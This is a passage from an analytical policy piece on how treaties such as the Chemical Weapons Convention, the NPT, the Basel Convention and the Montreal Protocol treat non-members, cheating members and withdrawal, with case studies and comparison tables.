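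A second test used each country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development to predict what consumption would have been without the convention. By 2008, the average adult was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than predicted. But any gap smaller than 364 was within the model's 95% range, so the convention could have reduced consumption by about 200 cigarettes per adult a year without the test detecting it.

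Forrest and colleagues replied that signing a treaty does not reduce smoking unless governments carry it out, and that many poorer countries lack the money to do so. Yach, Latif and Yurekli (2019), in *Do more to end smoking among the 1.3 billion tobacco users*, agreed with the study's overall conclusions but wanted more emphasis on quitting and on less harmful products. Their foundation was receiving $80 million a year from Philip Morris International, which sells such products.

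In *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention*, Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) used a similar method but reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that 2003 was the wrong starting point, because only five countries ratified that year, and that consumption in the 1970s is a poor predictor of the trend decades later.

| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
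|---|---|---|
| Countries | 71, including China | 170, excluding China |
| Main measure | Cigarettes per adult | Smoking among people under 25 |
| Starting point | Adoption in 2003 | Year each country ratified |
| Earlier trend | From 1970 | Previous ten years |
| Result for the world | No detectable change | Smoking rate 7.5% below the earlier trend after ten years |
| High-income countries | Consumption fell faster than predicted | Smoking rate fell more slowly than before |
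| Poorer countries | Consumption rose above the prediction | Smoking rate fell faster, especially in the poorest |

Paraje and colleagues estimated that there were 24 million fewer young smokers than there would have been if the earlier trend had continued, with a range from 0.4 million to 47.6 million. The estimate leaves out China, which has about a third of the world's smokers. The smoking rate among young Chinese people rose from 10.7% in the year China ratified the convention to 13.1% ten years later.

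The choice of starting point doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Hoffman and colleagues also tried counting from the year the convention became binding in each country, and still found no effect. They avoided datasets that fill gaps with smoothed estimates, because smoothing can hide the sudden changes this method is meant to detect. Paraje and colleagues used such a dataset and acknowledged the problem, though they got similar results from the 65 countries with the most surveys. Neither study compared members with non-members, so each relies on its own estimate of what would have happened without the convention.

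The studies also differ on which countries did better. Hoffman and colleagues suggested that stricter rules in rich countries may have led tobacco companies to shift their marketing and lobbying to poorer ones, where rising incomes were already making cigarettes more affordable. If so, this was a kind of leakage, but mostly between the convention's own members. A ban on trade with non-parties would have done little to stop it, because China, India and nearly every other large developing country except Indonesia had joined.

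## What have weapons, waste, shipping and finance agreements done about outsiders?

Agreements on activities that mainly endanger other countries, such as making nerve gas or shipping toxic scrap abroad, usually put more pressure on outsiders than the tobacco convention does, because smoking mostly harms the country where it happens. Some cut off supplies to outsiders, as the Montreal Protocol did. Others apply one standard to everyone who wants to use a port or a bank. The treaty banning nuclear tests has no penalty for outsiders, but it cannot take effect until the states most likely to stay out have joined.

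### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect on 29 April 1997, bans chemical weapons and requires its parties to destroy any they have. Many ingredients of these weapons are also used to make plastics, dyes and cosmetics, so the convention sorts the chemicals of concern into three lists, called schedules, each with its own rule on trade with non-parties. Rautenbach and Kumar explain these rules in *Chemical Weapons Convention*, written on behalf of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty.

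- Schedule 1 contains weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, and the ingredients for the last step in making them. They have almost no peaceful use. A party may send them only to another party, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes.
- Schedule 2 contains chemicals with limited commercial use, such as thiodiglycol, which textile makers use in dyeing. For the first three years, parties could sell these to a non-party that certified how it would use them. Since 29 April 2000 they may neither sell them to non-parties nor buy them from non-parties, except in consumer goods packed for retail sale and some products that contain very little of the chemical.
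- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, an ingredient of plastics. Parties may still export these to a non-party if its government certifies the quantities, the end uses and the names of the users, and promises not to pass them on.

The rules are therefore strictest where an outsider has the least trade to lose. Hardly any company needs sarin, but many need Schedule 3 chemicals, which an outsider can still buy with the right paperwork. A complete ban would have put more pressure on outsiders, but the parties' own chemical companies would have lost many customers. The convention required its parties to reconsider the rule on Schedule 3 after five years, and they have left the exports legal.

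Even these limited bans worried the American chemical industry. By early 1997 enough states had ratified the convention for it to take effect with or without the United States, whose Senate had not yet voted. At the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's hearings that April, published as *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Senator Joe Biden pointed out that the United States had itself insisted on the sanctions it now faced. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, warned that America's allies would have to impose them. The Chemical Manufacturers Association thought the sanctions could put $600 million of sales a year at risk, according to a White House fact sheet, *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*, posted online by the Federation of American Scientists. The association's president told the senators that the industry exported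 more than $60 billion of chemicals a year, so the threatened sales were about 1% of its exports.

Opponents at the hearing were more concerned about inspections. Ralph Johnson of Dixie Chemical, a Texas company that made none of the listed chemicals, feared that foreign inspectors would learn its manufacturing secrets. Others objected that the treaty would burden American companies while Libya, Iraq, Syria and North Korea stayed out.

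Nine days later the Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, and the United States ratified it just before it took effect. The prospect of losing 1% of one industry's exports almost certainly did not decide the vote alone. The country was already destroying its chemical weapons, and the association's board told senators that the treaty required other nations to do the same. But the trade rules gave the companies that would face most of the inspections a commercial reason to lobby for joining.

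By August 2025 the Chemical Weapons Convention had 193 parties, according to the OPCW's *Annual Report on the Implementation of the Action Plan for the Universality* (2025). Four states remained outside: Israel, which had signed but not ratified, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan, which had done neither. According to Arab News, a South Sudanese official once told an OPCW meeting that the country had nearly finished joining, so it seems to be slow rather than opposed. The other three have military reasons for staying out. Egypt, for example, has long linked its position to Israel's refusal to give up nuclear weapons, and losing access to textile chemicals would probably not change that. Syria also stayed out for sixteen years, and joined in 2013 only after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes.

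### Nuclear supplies and the exemption for India

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, all of which had tested a bomb before 1967. The other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and the treaty supports their access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. All three have nuclear weapons, though Israel does not acknowledge its own. None can join as a recognised nuclear-weapon state, so joining would require them to disarm.

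The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets its parties sell nuclear fuel and equipment to outsiders for peaceful purposes, provided that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can inspect what they sell and check that none of it goes into bombs. Because these inspections need only cover what is sold, an outsider could run an inspected foreign-supplied reactor alongside an uninspected weapons plant of its own.

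India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets guidelines for nuclear exports by consensus. The group is not a treaty, and its guidelines are not legally binding. In 1992 its members adopted a much stricter rule that required any buyer not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state to open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, including those it had built itself. The rule amounted to an embargo on any such buyer with a weapons programme.

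The Nuclear Suppliers Group's export restrictions affected the three outsiders very differently. Israel had no nuclear power stations to supply, and had built its main reactor with French help before the NPT existed. Pakistan had developed its bomb with centrifuge designs and parts that the engineer A. Q. Khan obtained in Europe, and it went on buying power reactors from China. When China joined the group in 2004, it said that its earlier contracts covered further sales to Pakistan, but other members disputed this. India had the most to gain from trade because it had a large nuclear power programme but little uranium, and by 2008 its reactors were running well below capacity.

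On 6 September 2008 the group exempted India from the condition on inspecting everything. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) records that members adopted the American proposal by consensus. The terms are in the *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers' Group (NSG)* (2008), which relies on several Indian promises:

- to separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civilian ones to inspection
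- not to supply enrichment or reprocessing technology, which can produce material for bombs, to states that lack it
- to match its export controls to the group's own
- to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests
- to work towards a treaty that would end the production of bomb material

In return, members could sell India fuel, equipment and technology for its inspected civilian facilities. India did not have to join the NPT, open its military plants or stop making weapons. The text has no explicit provision ending the trade after a nuclear test, but any member can call for consultations if it thinks they are needed, and the guideline that allows this specifically mentions nuclear explosions.

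India's prime minister welcomed the end of the country's "decades long isolation from the nuclear mainstream" (*Statement by the Prime Minister on the final outcome of the meeting*, Outlook India). WILPF, a women's peace organisation, said the exemption violated the NPT and that the United States had put heavy pressure on six governments that opposed it. Other critics argued that imported fuel for power stations would free India's own uranium for bombs. Supporters thought that India would not disarm in any case, and that inspections at its civilian sites and firm export controls were therefore a real gain.

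Both sides were partly right. India has since bought uranium from countries including Russia, Kazakhstan and Canada, and it has not tested another bomb. But it has not joined the NPT, and its arsenal has grown. Whatever pressure the embargo put on India to join is mostly gone, though it had not worked in decades.

The exemption has turned out to be less secure than India hoped. The group later banned sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to states outside the NPT. The Hindu reported that India's foreign minister told Parliament that the 2008 bargain involved commitments by both sides and that suppliers must honour theirs. India applied to join the group in 2016, but China has blocked it on the ground that India is outside the NPT. Pakistan wanted an exemption like India's but has not received one.

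### Hazardous waste and the American side agreements

The Basel Convention, which took effect in 1992, was a response to companies in rich countries dumping toxic waste in poor ones. Parties may send each other hazardous waste only if the importing country has agreed in writing. Article 4 forbids them to export such waste to a non-party or import it from one (InforMEA, *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes*). But Article 11 allows separate agreements with non-parties if these are "no less environmentally sound" than the convention, according to a summary by SPREP, the Pacific islands' environment agency.

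The United States is the main outsider and the main user of Article 11. The Senate consented to the convention in 1992, but Congress has never passed the legislation the president needs before ratifying, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Yang and Fulton (2016), in *The Case for U.S. Ratification of the Basel Convention on Hazardous Wastes*, argue that this lack of legal authority has been a bigger obstacle to ratification than the Washington politics that people usually blame.

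Meanwhile, the country has built up a set of agreements that cover much of the trade it wants. EPA's *International Agreements on Transboundary Shipments of Hazardous Waste* lists them:

- An agreement among OECD members covers waste that companies will recycle or otherwise recover.
- An agreement with Canada covers hazardous waste, household waste and ash from burning household waste, whether for recycling or disposal.
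- Mexico may send hazardous waste to the United States for recycling or disposal, while the United States may send it to Mexico only for recycling.
- Malaysia, Costa Rica and the Philippines may send waste to the United States but may not receive any under these agreements.

This arrangement achieves much of the convention's purpose. The United States can trade hazardous waste with countries that are likely to handle it properly, and has no agreement for sending it to most poorer countries. But the agreements also remove a large part of the United States' reason to join.

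In 2019 the parties extended the Basel Convention to most plastic scrap, starting in January 2021. EPA's *New International Requirements for the Export and Import of Plastic Recyclables* explains that American law does not regulate most exports of plastic scrap, so it was up to the parties to keep American shipments out. Two months before the new rules began, Canada and the United States agreed to go on trading non-hazardous plastic scrap without the usual notice and consent. In *Greens say U.S.-Canada plastic shipping violates treaty*, an article on the Basel Action Network's website, activists say that this breaks the convention because Canada has to make sure that American controls are equivalent. Under Basel, the two governments that want to trade largely judge for themselves whether their agreement is good enough, whereas the parties to the Montreal Protocol decide together which outsiders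 to exempt.

Malaysia took the opposite course from Canada. Since 1 July 2025 it has accepted plastic scrap only from Basel parties and from countries with a suitable separate agreement, a rule that excludes the United States. Staub (2025), in *Malaysia fully halting US plastic scrap imports*, reports that the United States sent Malaysia 78.5 million pounds (about 35,600 tonnes) in 2024, or 8.6% of American plastic scrap exports. Malaysia's rule came more than four years after the international one because each party has to put the convention into its own law.

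A party that has such a law must still enforce it. *The U.S is drowning Southeast Asia in a 'hidden tsunami'* (Ghosal, 2025) describes a two-year investigation by the Basel Action Network, a campaign group in Seattle, into exports of used electronics. The group estimated that about 33,000 tonnes leave American ports every month. It found that many of the containers went to countries that ban such imports, often under trade codes for raw metals or other goods. One of the ten companies the group named said it exported only working components and accused the group of bias, and another said it complied with all regulations. But Thai officials seized 238 tonnes of American electronic waste at Bangkok's port in May 2025.

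The ban still affects American businesses. In June 2026 the Environmental Technologies Trade Advisory Committee, which advises the Commerce Department, complained that being a non-party limits the country's access to scrap metal, plastics and electronics that its manufacturers need. Its letter, *Basel Convention Commercial Interests* (2026), asks the department to study ways to advance American interests under the convention but does not call for ratification. After more than thirty years, staying out costs industry enough to prompt complaints, but not enough to have made Congress act.

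### Ships and banks

Shipping treaties deal with outsiders by applying rules to their ships. A shipowner can register a vessel in almost any country, so a treaty that bound only its members' ships would give owners a reason to register in non-member countries. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, therefore requires members to apply its rules to non-members' ships as far as necessary to ensure that these get "no more favourable treatment". Treaties on safety at sea, crew training and seafarers' working conditions have similar clauses.

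Inspectors enforce the clause in port. They board a ship, check its equipment and papers against the treaty's standard, and can detain it until the owner fixes any serious faults. Port authorities in the same region share their results, so a ship with a bad record is likely to face more inspections at its next stop. A ship from a party can usually show a certificate from its government, which inspectors accept unless they see signs of trouble. Without such a certificate to rely on, a ship from a non-party may face a longer inspection.

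The United States has not joined the Maritime Labour Convention of 2006, which covers the working and living conditions of seafarers. American ships still call at ports in member countries, so the US Coast Guard offers them voluntary inspections and gives those that pass a statement to show foreign inspectors. Owners who use this service meet the treaty's standard even though their government has never accepted the treaty. The owner of a ship that trades worldwide has good reason to build and run it to the standard of the strictest ports it needs to visit.

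Nearly all the world's merchant shipping now sails under the flags of MARPOL parties. The port rule is probably one reason, since an owner gains little by choosing an outsider's flag, but insurers and cargo owners also demand proper certificates. The rule does not affect ships that avoid strict ports, as some of the old tankers carrying sanctioned oil do. Some of these tankers also sail under false flags.

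The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) does something similar for banking, without a treaty. The G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, created it in 1989 to fight money laundering, and it now has about forty members. It sets standards for governments on preventing money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Together with regional bodies, it evaluates almost every country and publishes lists of those that fall short.

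In 2000 and 2001 the FATF named 23 jurisdictions as uncooperative, none of them members. By October 2006 it had removed them all, after they changed their laws. Two of them, Russia and Israel, later became members, though the FATF suspended Russia in 2023. The FATF now keeps two lists. Countries on the "grey list" have agreed to fix their weaknesses under closer monitoring. The FATF tells all countries to check transactions with those on the "black list" more strictly, and in the worst cases to take countermeasures such as restricting business with the listed country's banks. Members can be listed too. Turkey was on the grey list from 2021 to 2024 and South Africa from 2023 to 2025.

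Much of the pressure comes from private banks, which face fines at home if they handle criminal money and so treat customers in a listed country as risky. The economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that grey-listing reduced a country's foreign capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Some of that fall may reflect other troubles in the same countries, but governments clearly worry about being listed. While Pakistan was on the grey list, from 2018 to 2022, its courts convicted the militant leader Hafiz Saeed of financing terrorism, after the authorities had left him largely alone for years.

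A government can get off either list by carrying out an agreed plan and letting the FATF's assessors confirm it on a visit. It doesn't have to join the FATF, and most countries could not. The lists have done much less to change states that already do little business with foreign banks. By late 2025 the black list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, and the first two had been on it for well over a decade.

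### The test ban and its 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It takes effect only when all 44 states named in an annex have ratified it, so any one of them can block it, however many other states ratify. The 44 are the states that took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. They include the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

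The negotiators set this condition because Russia, China and Britain did not want to give up testing for good while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to test. But it gave each of the 44 states a veto over a treaty that nearly all the others wanted. India objected during the negotiations that the condition was an attempt to force it to join, and refused to sign. The treaty provides for regular conferences on how to speed up ratification, but these cannot waive the condition.

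Nearly 180 states have ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but they do not include nine of the 44 that must ratify before it takes effect. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying. Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to match the American position.

The US Senate's votes on chemical weapons and nuclear tests show how much the condition for a treaty to take effect can matter. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 states. It had reached that number by April 1997, so a Senate refusal would have left the United States outside a working treaty whose members had to restrict trade with it. When the Senate rejected the test ban in October 1999, by 51 votes to 48, that treaty was not in force and staying out put no trade at risk.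 The two treaties also differed in substance, and many senators doubted that the United States could keep its nuclear weapons reliable without tests or detect small tests by other countries.

Yet most nuclear testing stopped after the treaty opened for signature in 1996. States had carried out more than 2,000 tests since 1945. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017. By the end of 2025, no other state was known to have set off a full-scale nuclear explosion since the treaty opened, though the United States has accused Russia of very small secret tests.

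The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is only partly responsible for the halt in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union stopped testing in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, all before the treaty opened for signature. The established nuclear powers also had less need to test, because they had learned a lot from past tests and could study their weapons with computer simulations. But signing committed the United States, Russia and China not to defeat the treaty's purpose while they remain signatories. The treaty's preparatory organisation also runs about 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six North Korean tests, so a state can't expect to hide a large test. The organisation cannot send inspectors to a suspected site until the treaty is in force.

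This restraint depends on each government choosing to continue it. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the United States to resume testing nuclear weapons on an equal basis with other countries, but the energy secretary then said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

A different agreement adds to the pressure on India. India's moratorium on testing is one of the promises behind the 2008 exemption, so a new test would put its supply of foreign uranium at risk. The exemption, rather than the supply rule it waives, thus gives India a material reason to respect the main rule of a treaty it refused to sign.

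### Why the exemptions matter as much as the bans

How much each outsider loses from a ban on trade with non-members depends on the ban's exemptions. Without the exemption in Article 11 of the Basel Convention, the United States would have had to stop trading hazardous waste with Canada and Mexico once those countries joined. Congress might then have passed the legislation the United States needed to join. But Canada and Mexico might instead have stayed out to protect the trade, which would have weakened the convention. Exemptions like this make it easier for a treaty to recruit an outsider's neighbours but harder to recruit the outsider.

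The effect of an exemption also depends on its conditions. A foreign ship gets into port by meeting the standard, and a listed country gets off the FATF's list by changing its laws and practice. In both cases the outsider does most of what the agreement's members want, even if it never joins. India's exemption set conditions on exports, testing and civilian nuclear power but let its weapons programme continue. Suppliers bargained for these secondary goals after largely giving up on the main one.

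It also matters who decides which outsiders are exempt. The Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India at the request of the United States, its most powerful member. This left Pakistan with a grievance and showed other holdouts that a large market and a powerful ally can do more to win an exemption than compliance. A general test that any state can apply to meet, such as the Montreal Protocol's, avoids this problem. But such a test works only if someone can check whether a state meets it, which is easier with a ship in harbour or a published banking law than with a military laboratory.

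| Agreement | What is denied | To whom | How an outsider escapes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Schedule 1 and 2 chemicals | All non-parties | By joining; Schedule 3 chemicals need only a certificate | 193 parties; Israel, Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan outside in August 2025 |
| NPT and Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear fuel, reactors and related technology | States without recognised weapons that keep any nuclear facility closed to inspection | By opening every facility, or by winning an exemption from all the suppliers | India exempt since 2008; Pakistan buys from China; Israel had little to lose; none has joined |
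| Basel Convention | Trade in hazardous waste and most plastic scrap | All non-parties | By making a separate agreement that is as environmentally sound | The United States remains outside and trades under its own agreements |
| Shipping treaties | Free use of members' ports | Ships below the standard, under any flag | By bringing the ship up to standard | Most ships comply; some avoid strict ports |
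| Financial Action Task Force | Easy dealings with foreign banks | Jurisdictions that fail its standards, members included | By changing laws and practice | Most listed jurisdictions reform; North Korea and Iran have not |
| Test-ban treaty | Nothing | Nobody | There is no penalty to escape | Not in force, with nine of 44 required states missing; only three states have openly tested since it opened for signature |

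## What happens when a member cheats or leaves?

A state can also free-ride on a treaty after joining it, either by breaking the rules or by keeping them for some years and then leaving. If members could cheat without consequences, a trade ban on outsiders would achieve little, because a government that feared the ban could join and carry on as before.

### The Montreal Protocol's procedure

The parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted a provisional procedure for handling breaches in 1990, finalized it in 1992 and revised it in 1998. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998) gives the current steps.

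1. Someone raises the problem. Another party can send the Secretariat a written complaint with evidence, the Secretariat can spot a possible breach while preparing its own reports, or a party can report itself if it cannot comply despite its best efforts.
2. The state concerned replies. The Secretariat forwards a complaint within two weeks, and the state normally has three months to answer. If it stays silent, the Secretariat sends a reminder, and the case goes forward within six months of the complaint.
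3. The Implementation Committee examines the case. Its members are ten parties, which the full membership elects for two years. It can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation, and it looks for an "amicable solution". A state involved in the case cannot help to draft the recommendations.
4. All the parties, at their regular meeting, decide what to do.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists the measures that the parties to the Montreal Protocol might take when a member does not comply. They can offer technical or financial help, issue a caution, or suspend some of the member's rights under the Protocol, including rights to trade and to funding. The list does not include fines or expulsion.

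In its first years, the Committee mostly tried to get missing data from parties. In 1993 it asked nine parties to explain why they had not reported the baseline figures the Protocol uses to measure cuts (Victor, 1996, *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*). Six attended, and five parties either brought the figures or sent them shortly before. Mauritania supplied its data almost as soon as it faced losing its grants.

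According to Victor, the procedure is so mild partly because many developing countries opposed harsh penalties for members, having joined to avoid the trade ban without knowing how they would comply. Cutting off their grants too readily might also have driven some of them to make the chemicals outside the treaty.

### Russia misses its deadline

The Soviet Union joined the Protocol in 1988 as an industrialised country, and Russia inherited the duty to give up CFCs by 1 January 1996. Russia had met earlier limits largely because its economy had collapsed and its factories were producing less. In May 1995 Russia, Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine warned the other parties that they might not comply, and Russia wanted up to five more years. The Committee treated the warning as a self-report, although Russia had not called it one.

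*Compliance and Transition* (Werksman 1996) reports that Russia argued that the Soviet Union, not Russia, had ratified the Protocol, and that the Soviet collapse was beyond its control. The first point was weak, since Russia had itself ratified the London Amendment within a month of the Soviet Union's end. Russia had a better case when it complained that it owed money to a fund for countries that were by then richer than it was.

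The parties responded in December 1995, a few weeks before the deadline, with the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*. It allowed Russia to export the controlled chemicals to industrialised parties among the former Soviet republics, as long as nobody there resold them to other parties. That implied a ban on exports to other industrialised parties, but the text did not mention direct exports to developing countries. Some developing countries, which competed with Russia for those sales, had wanted an explicit ban. Victor notes that, on one reading, these were the first substantial trade sanctions within the Montreal regime. Russia objected and demanded a vote, but the parties adopted the decision "by consensus", on the theory that one dissenter does not prevent a consensus.

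The same decision recommended aid for Russia, on the condition that it settle any problems with the Committee. Russia did not qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so it turned to another international fund, the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which released the money in three stages.

Russia could have given notice and left the treaty. Werksman thinks the trade restrictions would have made this awkward, because Russia could then have lost its CFC sales to developing members and its trade with other members in products containing the chemicals. Russia also depended on the goodwill of the industrialised countries that supported the treaty. So the ban on trade with non-members probably helped to keep a member from leaving, a benefit that ratification counts don't measure.

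Russia missed the deadline. It consumed 13,955 weighted tonnes of controlled chemicals in 1996, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*, though its CFC consumption had fallen by about two-fifths in a year. In 1998 the parties agreed to treat Russia like a member in good standing while it followed a new schedule ending in June 2000, and warned that they might restrict trade if it did not keep to the schedule. Russia missed the targets for 1999 and 2000 but closed its CFC production on 20 December 2000, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIII/17*. Its figures for 2001 confirmed that the phase-out was complete, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/35*.

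Money probably did more than the warnings to get Russia to comply. Russia had 47% of the world's latent capacity to make ozone-depleting chemicals, and ten governments and the GEF financed a $26.2 million grant, mostly to compensate seven producers for closing (*West to pay Russia to close down ozone depleting plants*, from the trade news site edie). The companies received the money only after inspectors confirmed the closures, and the World Bank planned to watch the sites for five more years (edie, *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*). The GEF's third stage, worth $31.3 million, also supported the closures. Russia finished about five years late, roughly the extension it had asked for at the start. A non-party using as many CFCs would have faced a full trade ban throughout.

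The parties have since tightened the rules on members slightly. *Article 4A* (Ozone Secretariat) requires a party that still makes a chemical for its own market after its deadline to ban exports of used and recycled stocks, which sellers could otherwise use as cover for new production. But the parties are still lenient about small breaches. In 2009 Russia broke the ban on trade with non-parties by exporting 70.2 tonnes of HCFCs to a state that had not joined two of the treaty's amendments. Russia then improved its controls, and the parties decided in *Decision XXIII/27* (Ozone Secretariat) that they did not need to take further action.

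### CFC-11 from eastern China

Russia had reported its own breach. The next large one came to light because scientists were measuring the air.

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Production should have ended worldwide by 2010, and governments were reporting almost none. Old foam still leaks the gas, but as that supply runs down, atmospheric levels should fall faster and faster. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) found that the amount in the atmosphere fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and only about half as fast after that.

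Two other measurements pointed to new emissions. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the northern hemisphere, where most emissions occur, and the southern had grown by 50%. At an observatory in Hawaii, autumn air that was high in CFC-11 was now also high in other industrial gases, and had often come from eastern Asia. The team put the increase in emissions at 13,000 tonnes a year, give or take 5,000, though changes in air circulation could account for up to half of it. Demolished buildings release CFC-11 too slowly to explain the increase, so the team suspected unreported production.

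Stations nearer the source, at Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, then narrowed the search. After 2012 they recorded bigger spikes of CFC-11 when polluted air passed over. Scientists traced the winds back and estimated that eastern China was emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year more than before, or 40 to 60% of the global increase, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*. Most of these extra emissions came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

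*Factsheet for two papers* (2021), from NOAA, the US agency that runs many of the measuring stations, lists annual emissions before, during and after the increase, in thousands of tonnes.

| Period | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (world figure to 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

China's environment ministry disputed the findings but agreed to build a monitoring network and raise the penalties for illegal producers, according to HVACR News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?* Exposing the illegal production probably helped end it, but may not have been the only cause. Emissions of two related chemicals suggest that production in eastern China fell during 2017 and 2018, so some of the decline may have come before the first paper appeared in May 2018.

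Montzka called the episode "a major test of the Montreal Protocol" and said the treaty appeared to have passed, according to CIRES, a research institute in Colorado. It passed late, about five years after the emissions rose, and by 2021 nobody had located the source of the rest of the emissions, because monitoring stations cover only part of the world. The Protocol's reporting system missed the breach because it relies on what governments declare. Companies evading Chinese law were probably responsible, and the Chinese government may not have known much more than the Secretariat did.

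### Leaving lawfully

A state that no longer wants to follow a treaty's rules can often leave openly. Most treaties in this field have a withdrawal clause that specifies how much notice a state must give and sometimes what reasons it must have.

| Treaty | Notice | Other conditions | States that have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | 1 year | Only after four years of obligations | None |
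| Paris Agreement on climate | 1 year | Only after three years in force | United States, twice |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 3 months | Extraordinary events | None |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 3 months | Extraordinary events | North Korea, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | Extraordinary events | United States, 2002 |
| Landmine convention | 6 months | Full explanation; no exit during a war | Five European states |

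Many arms treaties let a state withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized" its "supreme interests". The state must explain its reasons, in the NPT's case to the other parties and the UN Security Council, but it does not need anyone's approval. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, President George W. Bush cited the danger of attacks by terrorists and rogue states.

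Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, leaving a treaty ends a state's future duties but does not cancel its responsibility for earlier breaches. Leaving also does not automatically oblige the state to return what it lawfully acquired as a member. The state therefore keeps its trained engineers, and often its equipment too, unless the suppliers' contracts require its return. In 2009, after North Korea's exit from the NPT, the Security Council encouraged nuclear suppliers to reserve a right to get their goods back.

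### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985. By early 1993 international inspectors suspected that it had made more plutonium than it had declared, and asked to see two more sites. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would withdraw, citing that demand and joint American and South Korean military exercises. It suspended the notice on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect, after talks with the United States. A deal the next year froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

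That deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that only one day of its 1993 notice remained. It blamed hostile American policy and a resolution by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many parties do not recognise the withdrawal (Finke, *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, 2026), and the United States regards North Korea as violating the treaty.

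The three months' notice required to withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty was useful in 1993, because it gave diplomats a deadline and time to meet it. In 2003 North Korea gave them only one day. The Security Council imposed no sanctions until 2006, when North Korea tested missiles and then a nuclear bomb. By then North Korea already had the plutonium, so it was too late for suppliers to stop it by cutting off supplies, as they had done to states that never joined.

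### Five states leave the landmine convention

The 1997 landmine convention bans anti-personnel mines and requires its parties to destroy their stocks. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving it because the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly. Finland announced a similar plan two weeks later. The three Baltic states' withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026.

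All five withdrawing states border Russia, which has never joined the convention and has a large stock of mines. Russia was also outside the convention when Finland and Poland joined in 2012. But in 2022 it launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, where it has laid mines on a huge scale, and its neighbours began to think that they might have to stop an invasion themselves. They still had a choice, since Norway also borders Russia and stayed in.

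Ukraine could not withdraw in the same way, because a state at war remains bound by the convention until the war ends. In July 2025, Ukraine instead announced that it was suspending its participation, and several parties objected that the convention does not allow suspension.

The five governments faced little except criticism for leaving, since the convention has no trade ban or other penalty for outsiders. But they no longer had their old mines and had to start again. Finland alone had destroyed about a million, so it regained the right to use mines well before it had many.

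### How much notice should a treaty require?

Easy exit makes joining less risky. Suppose a government expects to gain 2 from a treaty unless an outsider races ahead, which it thinks has a one-in-five chance of happening. If that happened, it would lose 10 if it had to stay in the treaty and 3 if it could leave in time. A treaty with no exit therefore gives it an expected loss of 0.4, so it stays out, while a treaty with an exit gives it an expected gain of 1, so it joins. But the other members know that it may leave just when they most need its restraint, so they can rely less on its promise.

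A long notice period for withdrawal makes a treaty commitment firmer because it gives the other members time to bargain or prepare. *Exit, No Exit*, a 2010 article by Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, examines exit provisions. Finke reports that four months' notice is at the 28th percentile among 86 agreements in their data, so roughly seven in ten require more.

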